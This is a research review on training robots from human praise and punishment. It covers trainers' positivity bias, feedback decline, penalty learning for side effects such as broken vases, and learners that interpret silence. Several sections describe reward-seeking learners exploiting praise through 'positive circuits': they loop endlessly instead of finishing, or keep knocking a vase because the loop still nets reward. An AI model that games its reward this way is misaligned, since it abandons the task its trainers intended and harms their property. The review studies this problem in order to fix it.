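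For example, suppose a trip to the table is worth 10 to the trainer if the robot damages nothing, 6 if it dirties a rug and 0 if it breaks a vase. If the robot has always broken the vase, V is 0, and dirtying the rug has an advantage of 6 − 0 = +6, so the trainer praises it. If the robot has always avoided both, V is 10, and dirtying the rug has an advantage of 6 − 10 = −4, so the trainer punishes it. If the robot has always dirtied the rug, V is 6, and doing so again has an advantage of 6 − 6 = 0, so the trainer gives no feedback.

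A trainer can judge a robot's side effects more leniently if the robot was careless earlier. Suppose a robot uses Saisubramanian and colleagues' method, which records approved actions as harmless. If it broke several vases and then dirtied a rug, the trainer could praise the improvement, and the robot would record that dirtying rugs is harmless. If the robot had been careful from the start, the same trainer would have punished it for dirtying the rug, and it would have recorded a penalty.

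The dog experiment supports the idea that people's standards shift during training, but it does not show that shifting standards cause a decline in feedback. People judged a step that wasted time but did no damage, and they may be less forgiving of damage. The researchers also told people how good the dog was, so people may have responded to that description as well as to the dog's behaviour. And because people had to respond to every step, the experiment measured how they judged an action, not how often they chose to respond.

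The results also do not fit the advantage model exactly. The alright dog did the same thing on its third trip as on the first two, so the advantage of its first step was zero and people should have given no feedback. Instead they punished it, on average slightly more than they punished the good dog for getting worse. They probably did so because the instructions specified the fastest safe route and the dog was not taking it. People seem to combine a fixed standard with one that depends on past behaviour. This is mildly good news for side effects, because trainers may still object to damage that has become routine.

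*Yesterday's Reward is Today's Punishment* (Ramesh, Liu and colleagues, 2020) found a similar shift in standards in a much larger study, with 900 people in six experiments. People watched a program play an Atari game, rated it from 1 (terrible) to 5 (excellent), and then rated a second program of middling skill. In all three games tested, people who had just watched a poor player rated the middling program higher than people who had not watched any other player, and people who had just watched a strong player rated it lower. The effect was no longer significant in Pong when the second program came from late in training, perhaps because that program was hard to tell from the strong player. People rated whole games by different players, so the study shows how context changes ratings more directly than it shows what happens while someone trains a single robot.

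Ramesh and colleagues then simulated trainers who became stricter as a learner improved, by reducing the learner's rewards as its best score rose. In the game Breakout, the learner averaged 24.2 points with unchanged rewards, 0.3 when the rewards shrank exponentially with each new high score, and 40.9 when they shrank linearly in a single adjustment halfway through training. Declining rewards can therefore severely impair learning or leave it unharmed, depending on how steeply they fall and how often the trainer's standard changes.

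### How to tell fatigue from the other causes

None of these studies isolates fatigue. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* offers fatigue as an alternative explanation for earlier reports of declining feedback, but its experiment, three walks with a cartoon dog, was too short to test this.

A better test of fatigue would use a scripted robot, so that its performance does not depend on the feedback. Half the trainers would watch a robot that carries cups well throughout, and half would watch one that carries them badly. Within each half, some would see the robot knock over its first vase after 2 minutes and others after 14. The researchers would record whether each trainer punished the robot for this, and how quickly.

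If fatigue is the main cause, people should punish the late vase less often and more slowly than the early one, whichever robot they are watching, and a rest beforehand should reduce the difference. If satisfaction is the main cause, the difference should appear mostly with the good robot. A difference that appears only with the bad robot could mean that people have given up or that their standards have dropped. To distinguish between these two explanations, the researchers could make the robot react visibly whenever someone presses a key. That should encourage people who had given up, but it would give people with lower standards no reason to raise them.

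Some existing data could also help. The museum researchers recorded Mario's actions and when trainers gave each piece of feedback. Falling into a pit is a clear mistake at any point in the game, so comparing how often and how quickly trainers punished these falls in the first and last five minutes would show whether they had stopped responding to mistakes or had mostly stopped praising.

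## What praise-heavy feedback does to a robot that seeks reward

TAMER works well with trainers who mostly praise, because it chooses only the action it predicts will get the best immediate response. An ordinary reinforcement learner adds up reward over time, so if it counts praise as reward, the total may be highest when it never finishes the task. Knox and Stone, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, called this the positive circuits problem. A positive circuit is a loop of behaviour that earns more praise than punishment each time round.

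### How a loop can be worth more than the goal

Suppose a robot receives +1 for praise, −1 for punishment and 0 for silence. Its task is episodic, meaning that each attempt, or episode, ends when the robot delivers its cup. The robot's running total then stops growing.

With a discount factor of 1, a loop that nets +1 per round is worth 100 after 100 rounds, and an infinite amount if the robot never stops. Delivering the cup ends the attempt, so it brings only a finite reward, however warmly the trainer praises it. The robot therefore maximizes its reward by repeating the loop forever.

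A discount factor slightly below 1 makes the loop's value finite, but it can still be very large. If the loop earns r per step on average, its value is roughly

r + γr + γ²r + … = r / (1 − γ)

With γ = 0.99 and an average reward of 0.5 per step, circling forever is worth 0.5 / (1 − 0.99) = 50. If the goal is 19 steps away and the trainer praises each of the first 18 steps once, that praise is worth about 16.6 after discounting. The trainer would then have to press "good" about 40 times on arrival for finishing to be worth more than circling. With γ = 0.9, circling is worth only 5 and the praise along the way is worth 8.5, so the robot finishes.

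A positive circuit can include damage. If a trainer praises nine steps of a ten-step loop and punishes the one where the robot knocks against a vase, the loop nets +8 each time round. With γ = 0.99, repeating it is worth about 80, so the punishment does not stop the robot from doing so. To make the total negative, the trainer would have to press "bad" at least ten times per knock or stop praising the other steps.

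The punishment does have an effect if the robot can easily avoid the vase. A loop of ten praised steps earns +10, compared with +8 for the loop with the knock. But suppose avoiding the vase means replacing the knock with three steps that the trainer ignores. The clean loop then earns 9 over 12 steps, an average of 0.75 per step, while the loop with the knock averages 0.8. A robot with a discount factor of 0.99 would keep hitting the vase.

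This example is a calculation, not an experimental result, and it applies only to robots that count praise as positive reward. Saisubramanian and colleagues' penalty function assigns approval a penalty of 0, so praise cannot create a positive circuit.

### What happened when researchers raised the discount factor

Knox and Stone first tested the idea with feedback from the 19 people who had taught TAMER to drive a car up a steep hill (the mountain car task). They froze TAMER's model of each person's feedback and used its predictions as the reward for an ordinary reinforcement learner, with 15 discount factors from 0 to 1. Each learner made 4,000 attempts, each ending after 400 steps if the car had not reached the top.

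With a discount factor of 1, all 19 models produced the worst possible performance, with the car running out of time on every one of the last 500 attempts. With 0.99, 18 of the 19 did. The researchers watched five of the failing cars and saw each one repeat roughly the same circuit. These cars were good at collecting reward, since every model predicted more praise per attempt for the car trained with a discount factor of 1 than with 0. They also performed well at first and got worse with practice, as we would expect if they needed time to discover the circuits.

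This experiment may exaggerate the problem. The trainers had been teaching TAMER, which responds only to immediate feedback, and a frozen model cannot start giving negative feedback when the car goes in circles. Knox and Stone therefore ran a second experiment with live training. Paid online workers taught a simulated robot to find water in a grid of 30 squares, where the shortest route took 19 moves. Training stopped when the robot had reached the water five times or made 300 moves. The researchers randomly assigned each trainer a robot with a discount factor of 0, 0.7, 0.9, 0.99 or 1, and analysed 42 sessions.

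The robot, called VI-TAMER, used TAMER's predictions of feedback as its reward and planned with a method called value iteration. This method repeatedly recalculates the value of every square s:

V(s) = max over actions a of [R(s, a) + γV(s′)]

Here R(s, a) is the predicted feedback and s′ is the square that the action leads to. The robot went through all 30 squares about 40 times per move, so it nearly always had close to the best plan for the feedback it had received. Any failure was therefore probably due to what it was maximising rather than to poor planning.

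Success fell as the discount factor rose. Robots with a discount factor of 0 were significantly more likely to reach the water all five times than robots with 0.9 (p = 0.03) or 1 (p = 0.0006). The difference between 0 and 0.7 was not significant, but each group had only seven to ten people.

Of the 42 reward models, 35 contained at least one positive circuit. A robot that used one of those 35 models with a discount factor of 1 would never choose to finish, even if the trainer had successfully taught a robot with a lower discount factor. The seven trainers who avoided positive circuits all punished at least 1.6 times as much as they praised. Half of the trainers who punished more than they praised still created a positive circuit, because a single group of squares with net praise is enough to form one.

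Ho and colleagues found a similar result in their garden experiment, in which people judged separate moves by cartoon dogs. They calculated how a reward-seeking dog with a discount factor of 0.99 would act on each person's feedback, and for 38 of the 39 people, the dog would go round in a loop.

### Whether trainers become less positive

The balance of praise and punishment also changed with the discount factor. All ten trainers whose robots had a discount factor of 0 gave more praise than punishment. At 0.7, five of eight trainers gave more praise, two gave more punishment, and one gave equal amounts. At 0.99 and 1, most trainers gave more punishment than praise.

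Knox and Stone suggest two reasons why successful trainers were more negative at high discount factors. Generous trainers tend to fail when the discount factor is high, so those who succeed are the less generous ones. Trainers may also change their feedback in response to the robot. The first reason doesn't explain why the same trend appeared among all 42 trainers, successful or not. Because the researchers assigned the discount factors at random, the robots' behaviour probably caused that trend, so positivity depends partly on the learner.

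It is less clear that people became stricter. Trainers who always praise right moves and punish wrong ones will punish a robot more if it keeps going the wrong way, even if their standards haven't changed. The total balance of praise and punishment is therefore not enough to tell whether trainers deliberately changed strategy, although the trainer who found that only the punishment key worked was trying to adapt to the robot.

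Ho and colleagues' later experiments favour the view that people keep the same strategy. In three experiments, 540 people taught a cartoon dog or child to follow a path to a destination. Some learners treated feedback as reward to collect, and others treated it as information about which actions were correct. Ho and colleagues found no sign that people cut their praise for correct steps when the learner was exploiting it. In one experiment, people gave slightly more praise to reward-seeking learners that planned ahead, even though these were particularly good at exploiting it. People easily taught the whole task to the learners that treated feedback as information, but often failed with the reward-seeking ones, which collected praise along the path instead of finishing.

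The two sets of results are compatible. Ho and colleagues measured responses to particular correct steps, while Knox and Stone measured the overall balance of praise and punishment, which also depends on how many mistakes the robot makes. Trainers could praise correct steps as much as before and still give more punishment overall if the robot made more mistakes.

Praise may also fade when the learner does well, which would weaken positive circuits. Ho and colleagues showed people a dog that improved over several simulated days, whatever feedback people gave, and then walked the six-step garden loop from the researchers' first experiment. With each step again scored from −1 to +1, the loop earned an average of +0.67 after two days of perfect behaviour. In a separate experiment with seven perfect days, it earned +0.19, not significantly different from zero. So a decline in feedback can help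 a reward-seeking robot if people praise less but keep punishing. However, people were still praising correct steps at the end, so shorter loops along the path could have continued to earn net positive reward.

### Valuing only immediate reward

The simplest remedy is a discount factor of 0, which TAMER uses and which gave the best results in the grid experiment. Knox and Stone note that designers who write their own reward functions rarely use discount factors below 0.9, but earlier researchers had already gone lower, using 0.7 for Cobot, the chat program, and 0.75 in the experiments with Sophie, the cake-baking robot. At 0.75, a loop that averages a reward of 0.5 per step is worth only 2.

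The drawback is that the trainer has to teach every move. Feedback can train such a robot which way to turn in each square, but not that the aim is to reach the water. If the usual route is blocked, the robot cannot use the value of the goal to work out another one.

This could also matter for side effects. Suppose a narrow corridor leads to a spot from which the robot can only continue by hitting a vase. If the trainer punishes only the collision, a robot with a discount factor of 0 has no reason to stay out of the corridor. The trainer would have to foresee the collision and punish the robot for turning into the corridor. This is an inference, since Knox and Stone did not test a case like this.

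### Treating the task as continuing

The other remedy keeps the high discount factor but makes the task continuing, so that reaching the goal takes the robot back to the start, where it can earn more praise. The robot's total reward keeps growing even though the attempt may look finished to the trainer.

Making a task continuing stops a trainer's general generosity from favouring delay. Suppose a trainer adds 1 to the feedback for every step. In an episodic task, the extra points make longer attempts more valuable. In a continuing task with a discount factor γ below 1, they add the same 1 / (1 − γ) to the value of every plan, so the best plan stays the same.

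Uneven praise can still lead the robot to prefer the loop past the vase to the delivery. The loop averages a reward of 0.8 per step. The delivery averages 1 if the trainer praises every step, but only 0.5 if the trainer praises half the steps and ignores the rest.

Knox and Stone repeated the grid experiment in this form with 107 trainers after exclusions. At a discount factor of 0.99, 19 of 23 robots reached the water all five times, the highest success rate of any group. The groups with discount factors below 1 did not differ significantly, and among their successful trainers the balance of praise and punishment no longer changed with the discount factor. Twelve of 23 robots succeeded at a discount factor of 1, which researchers normally avoid in continuing tasks because the total reward can be infinite.

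The researchers then tested what the successful robots had learned. They started each robot from ten squares off the best route, and 18 of the 19 robots with a discount factor of 0.99 reached the water from all ten. Robots with lower discount factors did so less often, although they may also have had less experience of those squares. The researchers next blocked the best route near the water:

| Discount factor | Successful robots that found another way |
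|---|---|
| Below 0.9 | None |
| 0.9 | 1 of 14 |
| 0.99 | 9 of 19 |
| 1 | 1 of 12 |

Looking ahead therefore helps a robot that can do it properly. A household robot that has learned the value of delivering cups, for instance, might find its own way round an obstacle. However, VI-TAMER needs a model of where each action leads and has to keep recalculating the value of every state. This computation is easy with 30 squares but impractical in a home, where the state includes the position of every object.

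### Why robots that plan locally still struggle

In large environments, learning agents usually spend most of their computation on states they can reach soon. Knox and Stone built a version of VI-TAMER that works this way. Before each move, it simulated many possible sequences of up to 40 steps from its current square and updated the values of the squares along them, so nearby squares received far more updates than distant ones.

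With a discount factor of 0.99 and a continuing task, this local planner did much worse than the original. It took a median of 250 moves to first reach the water, compared with 70 for the planner that updated every square. It was also significantly less likely to reach the water ten times.

Knox and Stone, in *Learning Non-Myopically from Human-Generated Reward*, suggest that positivity worsens the local planner's neglect of distant squares. Every value starts at 0. When the trainer praises the robot's first moves, the squares around it rise above 0, while squares it has not considered stay at 0. Because the familiar area has higher values, the robot stays there and keeps updating the same squares. The trainer cannot praise moves near the water until the robot gets there, and without that praise the robot has little reason to go. Maps of the learned values supported this explanation by showing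 that many distant squares had never been updated.

The local planner also made fewer updates, a median of 589 per move compared with about 4,800. The researchers doubt that this explains the gap, because even four times as many updates would have deepened its full search by less than one step. They did not test their own explanation directly, for example by giving the local planner feedback with less praise.

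Making the task continuing did not clearly help the local planner. Of the robots that completed a perfect run early on, 4 of 11 later got worse in the continuing task, compared with 7 of 9 in the episodic one, but this difference was only marginally significant. The mountain-car learner, which also updates mostly nearby states, gained more. With a discount factor of 0.99, making its task continuing cut about 153 steps per attempt, but it still did poorly at discount factors above 0.9.

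One possible fix is to start every value high, so that unexplored squares look attractive. Knox and Stone warn that the robot would then try almost everything, including actions the trainer had discouraged, and would seem unable to learn. They expect this to frustrate and exhaust trainers. A robot exploring this way around vases could also break them. The robot also has to revise its values as feedback arrives. If it resets them to a high level each time, it loses what it has learned, but if it sets them high only once, the encouragement to explore soon wears off. In their later paper, Knox and Stone propose a milder version that starts from an estimate of the average reward, but they do not test it.

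### A pit on the way to the goal

One of these grid experiments comes closest to testing whether a robot learns to avoid harm. The researchers added a black pit nearer to the start than the water and told trainers to keep the robot out of the pit. After exclusions, 59 people trained robots that had a discount factor of 0.99 and used either the full planner or the local one. In the episodic version, falling into the pit or reaching the water ended the attempt. In the continuing version, either event returned the robot to the start, and its total reward kept growing.

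One crude solution to positive circuits is to punish every move. In an episodic task with only a goal, this works because the robot will hurry to the goal to end the punishment. If there is also a pit closer than the goal, the quickest way to end the punishment is to fall in, so trainers have to distinguish good moves from bad ones.

The full planner did significantly better in the continuing version than in the episodic one on all three measures: reaching the water ten times, the number of completed runs, and the time taken to first reach the water. In the continuing version, it also scored better than the local planner on all three, but only the time to first reach the water differed significantly at the 0.05 threshold. In the episodic version, the local planner was more likely than the full planner to reach the water ten times (p = 0.04). Knox and Stone suspect that this was because the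 local planner was worse at finding positive circuits. None of the measures counts falls into the pit, so they show how well people taught the task despite a hazard, not how well the robots learned to avoid it.

A pit also differs from a side effect, such as a broken vase, in how it affects the robot's reward. Falling in wastes the robot's progress, so even a trainer who cares only about the water has a reason to punish the fall. In the episodic version, falling in also cuts off future praise, so a robot with a generous trainer has a reason to avoid the pit even if nobody punishes the fall. After breaking a vase, the robot can still deliver the cup and collect its praise, perhaps sooner than if it had gone round.

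One of Ho and colleagues' experiments comes closer to testing side effects. People taught a cartoon child with muddy shoes to reach the bathroom by walking on the wooden floor and not the white carpet. Stepping on the carpet did not end the attempt. Over the last four simulated days, reward-seeking learners were worse than the others at reaching the bathroom, but there was no detectable difference in how well they kept off the carpet. They could collect plenty of praise by pacing back and forth on the wood, which kept them off the carpet. However, the instructions had told people to protect the carpet, and people had to choose a response after every step. A trainer who is thinking only about cups might punish far fewer collisions, and the loop that earns the robot the most reward could then include hitting the vase.

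## How disapproval of side effects becomes sparse and skewed

A robot that learns only from penalties avoids positive circuits, in which an agent repeats a loop of actions to accumulate reward. But it learns about harm only from disapproval, and most of what a household robot does is harmless. Even an attentive trainer therefore has few chances to disapprove, and a lenient or tired one misses most of them.

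### A session of 1,000 actions

Suppose the cup-carrying robot takes 1,000 actions in a session, and 20 of them knock over a vase. In the trainer model of Loftin and colleagues, those 20 actions are wrong and the other 980 are correct. Take the same two trainers as before: both have ε = 0.05 and μ+ = 0.1, while μ− is 0.9 for the reward-focused trainer and 0.1 for the balanced one. These numbers are an illustration, since nobody measured them on broken vases. The model then predicts these average counts:

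| Action and response | Reward-focused trainer | Balanced trainer |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, punished | 1.9 | 17.1 |
| Harmful, praised | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Harmful, silence | 17.2 | 2.0 |
| Harmless, punished | 4.9 | 44.1 |
| Harmless, praised | 837.9 | 837.9 |
| Harmless, silence | 137.2 | 98.0 |

The reward-focused trainer punishes about two of the 20 knocks and says nothing about 17 of them. But this trainer also punishes only about 5 harmless actions, while the balanced trainer punishes 44. Both kinds of punishment fall by the same factor of nine, so 28% of each trainer's punishments are deserved (1.9 of 6.8 for the reward-focused trainer and 17.1 of 61.2 for the balanced trainer).

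This is no coincidence. If h is the fraction of actions that are harmful, the deserved share is

(1 − ε)h / [(1 − ε)h + ε(1 − h)]

The trainer's willingness to punish, 1 − μ−, multiplies every term and cancels out, so withholding punishment gives the robot fewer punishments without changing how reliable they are. The share of punishments that follow harmful actions is low because harm is rare, so a small error rate over 980 harmless actions produces more punishments than a high success rate over 20 harmful ones. If 10% of the actions were harmful, the share would be 68%. With 2% harmful, as here, and the average error rates that Loftin and colleagues measured, it would be 37% for one group of paid workers (ε = 0.034) and 18% for volunteers (ε = 0.085).

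The reward-focused column shows the pessimistic case. Only about one in ten of the paid workers' sessions with a cartoon robot was reward-focused, so the balanced column may describe many trainers better, at least before they tire.

### When the harm comes late

If feedback doesn't decline, the chance that the reward-focused trainer correctly punishes at least one of the 20 knocks is 1 − 0.905²⁰, or about 86%. The chance is lower if the trainer's response rate halves with each quarter of the session. If all 20 knocks then happen in the last quarter, perhaps because the robot has only just started work in the room with the vases, the trainer responds an eighth as often as at the start. The chance of a punishment per knock drops from 9.5% to 1.2%, and the chance of at least one correct punishment drops to about 21%. If the knocks are instead spread evenly over the session, the chance of at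 least one is about 60%.

When the robot encounters the vases late in training, the balanced trainer still has a 90% chance of punishing at least one knock. But the expected number of correct punishments falls from 17.1 to 2.1, which is about what the reward-focused trainer gave with no decline.

When harm occurs late in the session, punishments also become less reliable, which withholding alone did not cause. The share of punishments that are deserved falls from 28% to about 9%, again for both trainers, because most of the mistaken ones come from early in the session, when the trainer was responding often and there was nothing to object to.

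All of this assumes that praise and punishment decline together, as they might with fatigue. Some trainers instead get stricter. In the first volunteer study by Loftin and colleagues, ten sessions went from reward-focused in the first half to balanced in the second, and four went the other way. The researchers suggest that once the animal was mostly right, trainers began to single out its mistakes. In the second study, two sessions switched in each direction. If people respond to a late broken vase by getting stricter, the 21% figure is far too pessimistic. But these switches were uncommon, and about 85% of the sessions in the first study kept one strategy throughout.

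### What the labels do to the penalty function

The learner in *Adaptive querying for reward learning from human feedback* starts by labelling every action in every state as safe. If the 20 knocks were 20 unrelated kinds of harm, the reward-focused trainer's feedback would correct the labels for about two of them, and the other 18 would keep a penalty of zero. The robot would continue to cause those 18 kinds of harm whenever doing so saved it a move.

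Most harms resemble one another, though, and a learner can generalise. Saisubramanian and colleagues predict penalties with a random forest, a collection of decision trees that in effect averages the labels of similar examples. Disapproved actions have a penalty of 10 in their experiments. Suppose the robot describes all 20 knocks in the same way and averages their labels. The average depends on what it does with silence:

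| What the robot does with silence | Average penalty, reward-focused trainer | Average penalty, balanced trainer |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores it | 6.8 | 9.5 |
| Records it as approval | 0.95 | 8.55 |

In the earlier example, going round the vase took six more moves than driving through it, so the robot goes round only if the penalty for hitting the vase is above 6. With a balanced trainer, the robot goes round whether or not it records silence as approval. With a reward-focused trainer, it keeps hitting the vase if it records silence as approval. Saisubramanian and colleagues record silence as approval when a person watches the robot and can interrupt it, which is harmless only if the person interrupts reliably.

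The figure of 6.8 depends heavily on luck because it comes from fewer than three labels on average. One mistaken "good" beside one correct "bad" brings the average down to 5. Under the trainer model, a robot that ignores silence ends up with a penalty above 6 in only about 58% of sessions with a reward-focused trainer, compared with practically all sessions with a balanced trainer.

Generalising also removes most of the harm from mistaken punishments. The reward-focused trainer's 4.9 mistaken punishments are spread over more than 800 labelled harmless actions. If the robot treats all of these actions as "driving over empty floor", their average penalty is 0.06, which is too small to change any route. The 28% figure matters for a robot that can't generalise, because nearly three quarters of the situations it marks as harmful would be safe.

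Generalising too broadly is just as bad. If the robot's description of its surroundings leaves out vases, it can't distinguish knocking into one from crossing empty floor, and the reward-focused trainer's 6.8 punishments are averaged with 839 instances of praise. The average penalty is then 0.08 whether or not the robot hits a vase. Side effects are by definition left out of the task description, so a robot could easily fail this way. Saisubramanian and colleagues tested this by removing the floor surface from the description used by a simulated box-pushing robot, and puddles and pedestrians from the one used by a simulated car. Both learned to avoid side effects less well.

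Having so few examples can also distort how the model's settings are chosen. Both penalty-learning studies choose the settings of their random forests by three-fold cross-validation. This splits the labels into three parts and, for each part, tests a model trained on the other two. Two disapprovals can't cover three parts, so at least one test contains no correctly labelled harm. A model that predicts "safe" everywhere would also match more than 99% of the reward-focused trainer's labels. The procedure could therefore settle on a model much like that one, though neither study tried it with labels this lopsided.

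Saisubramanian and colleagues had a robot ask a simulated person about randomly chosen actions. The person was either strict, disapproving of every harmful action, or lenient, disapproving only of severe harm. When the robot could avoid all damage, 500 answers from the strict person reduced side effects significantly. The lenient person's answers worked less well because they never identified mild harm, and asking more questions could not have changed that. This is the nearest thing to an experiment on positivity bias in a robot that learns penalties, although the researchers programmed the bias into the simulated person.

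The strict person's answers also became less useful when the robot could not reach its goal without some damage, because they penalized mild and severe harm equally. A trainer who objects only to the worst damage lets the robot distinguish it from milder damage.

In another format, the person demonstrated the whole task, and the robot marked its own action as harmful wherever it differed from the person's. Extra demonstrations did not always reduce the damage. Saisubramanian and colleagues attribute this to a shortage of harmful examples and a lack of information about places the demonstrations never visited. The robot still did better than one that learned nothing. In *Adaptive querying for reward learning from human feedback*, approval and disapproval also took more samples than corrections to teach the robot which actions were harmful.

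Almost all of this feedback came from programs. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) tested a way of learning from ratings, both in simulation and with eight people. It warns that models built only on simulated feedback may not cope with the biases of real people. Positivity bias and feedback decline are two such biases.

If feedback declines during a session, the penalty function will also cover early side effects better than late ones. Suppose a balanced trainer watches the robot dirty a rug ten times in the first quarter of a session and knock over a vase ten times in the last, with the response rate halving each quarter as before. The trainer correctly punishes about 8.6 of the rug incidents and 1.1 of the vase incidents. The robot therefore gets much more evidence about rugs than about vases, although the trainer may care much more about vases. These figures are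 calculated from the model, and no experiment has compared early and late kinds of harm.

### Experiments that removed negative feedback

Two studies removed a learner's negative feedback and measured how much worse it performed. Both concern mistakes in a task, so applying their results to side effects is an inference.

*Continual Learning for Instruction Following from Realtime Feedback* (Suhr and Artzi, 2022) uses a game in which a person and a program collect matching cards in a shared 3D world. The person types instructions, watches the program carry them out, and can press a positive or negative button at any time. After each batch of games, the researchers retrain the program on all the feedback so far and use it in the next batch. Like TAMER, the program is trained to maximize only immediate reward.

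The researchers ran several versions side by side for five rounds, with 200 games per version in each round. One version learned from all the feedback, and another from positive feedback only. Both started from the same program, which followed 70.6% of instructions correctly. They performed the same in the early rounds, but a gap appeared around the third. In the fourth, the all-feedback version reached 81.0% and the positive-only version 76.8%. Users also praised the positive-only version less and punished it more.

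Praise alone still taught the program a good deal, improving it by about 6 percentage points, compared with 10 when negative feedback was included. The program learned noticeably faster with negative feedback even though there was little of it. In a longer experiment with the full method, users gave positive feedback on 44.9% of actions and negative feedback on 10.1% in the first round. By the eleventh round, positive feedback had risen to 60.3% and negative feedback had fallen to 4.7%.

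Some of the gap may come from how Suhr and Artzi removed the negative feedback. Their method gives an action with no feedback of its own the reward of the next action that has some, up to eight actions later. They deleted the negative feedback before applying this rule, so an action that a user had punished could receive praise meant for a later one. The positive-only program may have learned that some of its mistakes were good, much like a penalty learner that treats silence as approval.

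Suhr and Artzi's users also didn't know that their negative feedback was being discarded, and they pressed the negative button as usual. Trainers who choose to give only praise might compensate by placing it more carefully, but Suhr and Artzi did not test an interface with only a positive button.

The second study found a larger loss. Appelgren and Lascarides (2023), in *Learning Manner of Execution from Partial Corrections*, simulated a learner that has to work out how to do something, as a cleaning robot might have to learn to wipe up almonds gently and ink firmly. The learner sees a coloured shape and chooses a speed, an energy and a direction. A simulated teacher then says "yes" or offers a correction such as "no, do it gently". The researchers counted how many of 100 situations ended in a correction, a number they call regret:

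| Learner | Regret when half the rules came as partial corrections | Regret when the teacher always stated the full rule |
|---|---|---|
| Full learner | 11 ± 4 | 5 ± 2 |
| Ignores "yes" | 13 ± 6 | 7 ± 3 |
| Makes no use of negative examples | 22 ± 13 | 10 ± 7 |
| Acts at random | 31 ± 18 | 16 ± 11 |

In a partial correction, the trainer states the right manner but not the colour or shape that requires it. In both conditions, losing the negative examples doubled the number of mistakes, while losing the praise added only two mistakes.

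The learner without negative examples still heard every correction and still learned from it that, say, red squares need a gentle touch, so the experiment did not test a teacher who never objects. The learner only failed to record the movement it had just made as an example of "not gentle". Appelgren and Lascarides say it is unclear why this hurt performance so much, and suggest that the learner may have been too unsure of the rules to use its positive examples. The results also varied widely across the five trials.

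One likely reason the two studies differ is that their learners had different starting points. Suhr and Artzi's program had already trained on thousands of human demonstrations, so it could roughly do the task, and praise could refine its behavior. Appelgren and Lascarides' learner had yet to learn what "gently" meant. A penalty learner is more like the second, since it has to learn from scratch that vases matter.

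A penalty learner should lose more than either. Praise helped Suhr and Artzi's program avoid mistakes because it made the praised actions more likely and the wrong ones less likely. Praise can't do that in a penalty function. Without disapproval, every penalty stays at zero, and the robot behaves as if it had never had a trainer. Both penalty-learning studies include such a robot as their worst case. In the navigation test in *Adaptive querying for reward learning from human feedback*, it did the most damage on the way to its goal. But it got there at an average cost of 36, compared with 51 for a robot that knew all the penalties, so an owner who looked only at speed would think it the better robot.

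### Whether people punish damage more readily

People may let a clumsy turn pass but still shout when something breaks, whereas the pessimistic figures all assume that trainers treat a broken vase like any other mistake. Ho and colleagues begin their 2019 paper with two examples of teaching: parents give a toddler candy for using the toilet, and a gardener buys an electric collar for a dog that has trampled the flowerbeds.

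If the objection is right, the numbers change a lot. Suppose a trainer is reward-focused about ordinary mistakes but punishes damage as readily as a balanced trainer does. This trainer correctly punishes 17.1 of the 20 knocks and makes only 4.9 false accusations. The deserved share of punishments rises from 28% to 78%, and the robot learns better than it would from a trainer who is strict about everything. Withholding punishment leaves the share unchanged only if trainers withhold it equally for all kinds of mistakes.

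The objection has some theoretical support. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* describes a strategy called differential feedback, in which the trainer responds more strongly the more the behaviour has improved or worsened. Such a trainer would respond much more strongly to a first broken vase than to a slow turn. With only a single "bad" key, the trainer could not convey that extra strength to the robot, but would at least be likely to press the key.

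The experimental evidence is limited and mixed. In the garden experiment by Ho and colleagues, the participants who rewarded any step onto the path still punished steps into the garden, so people keep track of forbidden places separately from progress. But they did not punish those steps especially hard. On the loop along the path and back through the garden, 85% of participants gave rewards at least as large as their punishments.

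In Lakatos and colleagues' bottle experiment, which more closely resembles real damage, most people told the robot not to knock the bottle over, but only about a third scolded it.

In both experiments, the lesson was about the harm itself. The trainer studies gave people a task and measured how they responded to success and failure at it, while the penalty-learning studies relied mostly on simulated people. None of these studies measured positivity bias or feedback decline for true side effects, meaning damage that nobody had told the trainer to look for. They leave open how often people notice such damage and how readily they punish it.

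Whether trainers notice a side effect could matter more than how lenient they are. Suppose a balanced trainer is thinking about cups and notices only half of the 20 knocks. The trainer judges the other ten by how well the robot is carrying its cup, and usually praises them. On average, the trainer punishes nine knocks, praises nine and gives no feedback on two. A robot that ignores the two without feedback and averages the rest learns a penalty of 5, which is less than the six moves it would take to go round the vase.

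## Learning rules that interpret silence and correct for the trainer

In the 1,000-action example, the reward-focused trainer stayed silent after about 17 of the 20 knocks. The robot can learn from those silences if its software gives a score of zero to actions that drew no feedback, but not if the software skips those actions.

Loftin and colleagues built two simple learners to compare with their own algorithms. Both score praise as +1 and punishment as −1, average the scores for each action in each situation, and choose the action with the highest average. The skipping learner ignores silence, as TAMER does, and the zero-scoring learner counts silence as a zero in the average, as Cobot did.

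A robot that records silence as zero and averages its feedback treats silence as a mild punishment. If the trainer praises the robot for going round the vase and stays silent when it drives through, the averages are 1 and 0, so the robot learns to go round, which is correct if the trainer meant the silence as a complaint. But if a satisfied trainer praises a good route once and then ignores it nine times, the route's average drops to 0.1, and the robot will abandon it for any alternative that it has tried once and been praised for. *Learning Something from Nothing*, by Loftin, Peng and colleagues, points out that a learner that receives a zero could keep the action, because zero is better than −1, or change it, because another action might earn +1.

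Some current systems give silence its own label. *Learning through Discernment* (2026) describes a small language model that learns from users' reactions to its work. Another part of the system grades each reaction as 100, 80, 20 or 0, or as "null" if the reaction reveals nothing about the result. The developers added 5,739 silent or noncommittal replies, labelled null, to the training data for this grading. The null label stops silence from counting as a poor grade, but it also discards anything the user meant by staying silent.

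### SABL: silence as evidence

Loftin and colleagues' algorithm SABL (strategy-aware Bayesian learning) calculates how probable it is that each action is the one the trainer wants. It uses their trainer model, with its error rate ε and its probabilities of silence after actions judged correct (μ+) and wrong (μ−). For each situation, it works as follows:

1. It starts by giving every action the same probability of being correct. With four directions to choose from, each gets 25%.
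2. It takes the action with the highest probability and records whether the trainer praises it, punishes it or stays silent.
3. For each action, it calculates how likely that response would be if that action were the correct one.
4. It multiplies each action's probability by this likelihood, then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1.

Suppose the on-screen dog runs up, and SABL assumes a reward-focused trainer with ε = 0.05, μ+ = 0.1 and μ− = 0.9. The update depends on the response:

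| Response | Likelihood if "up" is correct | Likelihood if "up" is wrong | New probability that "up" is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Praise | 85.5% | 4.5% | 86% |
| Punishment | 0.5% | 9.5% | 2% |
| Silence | 14% | 86% | 5% |

Silence is about 6.1 times as likely after a wrong action as after a correct one (0.86 / 0.14), so a single silence is enough to make the dog try another direction. Punishment is stronger evidence, because it is 19 times as likely after a wrong action as after a correct one. Two silences together are about 38 times as likely after a wrong action, which is enough to outweigh one mistaken "good".

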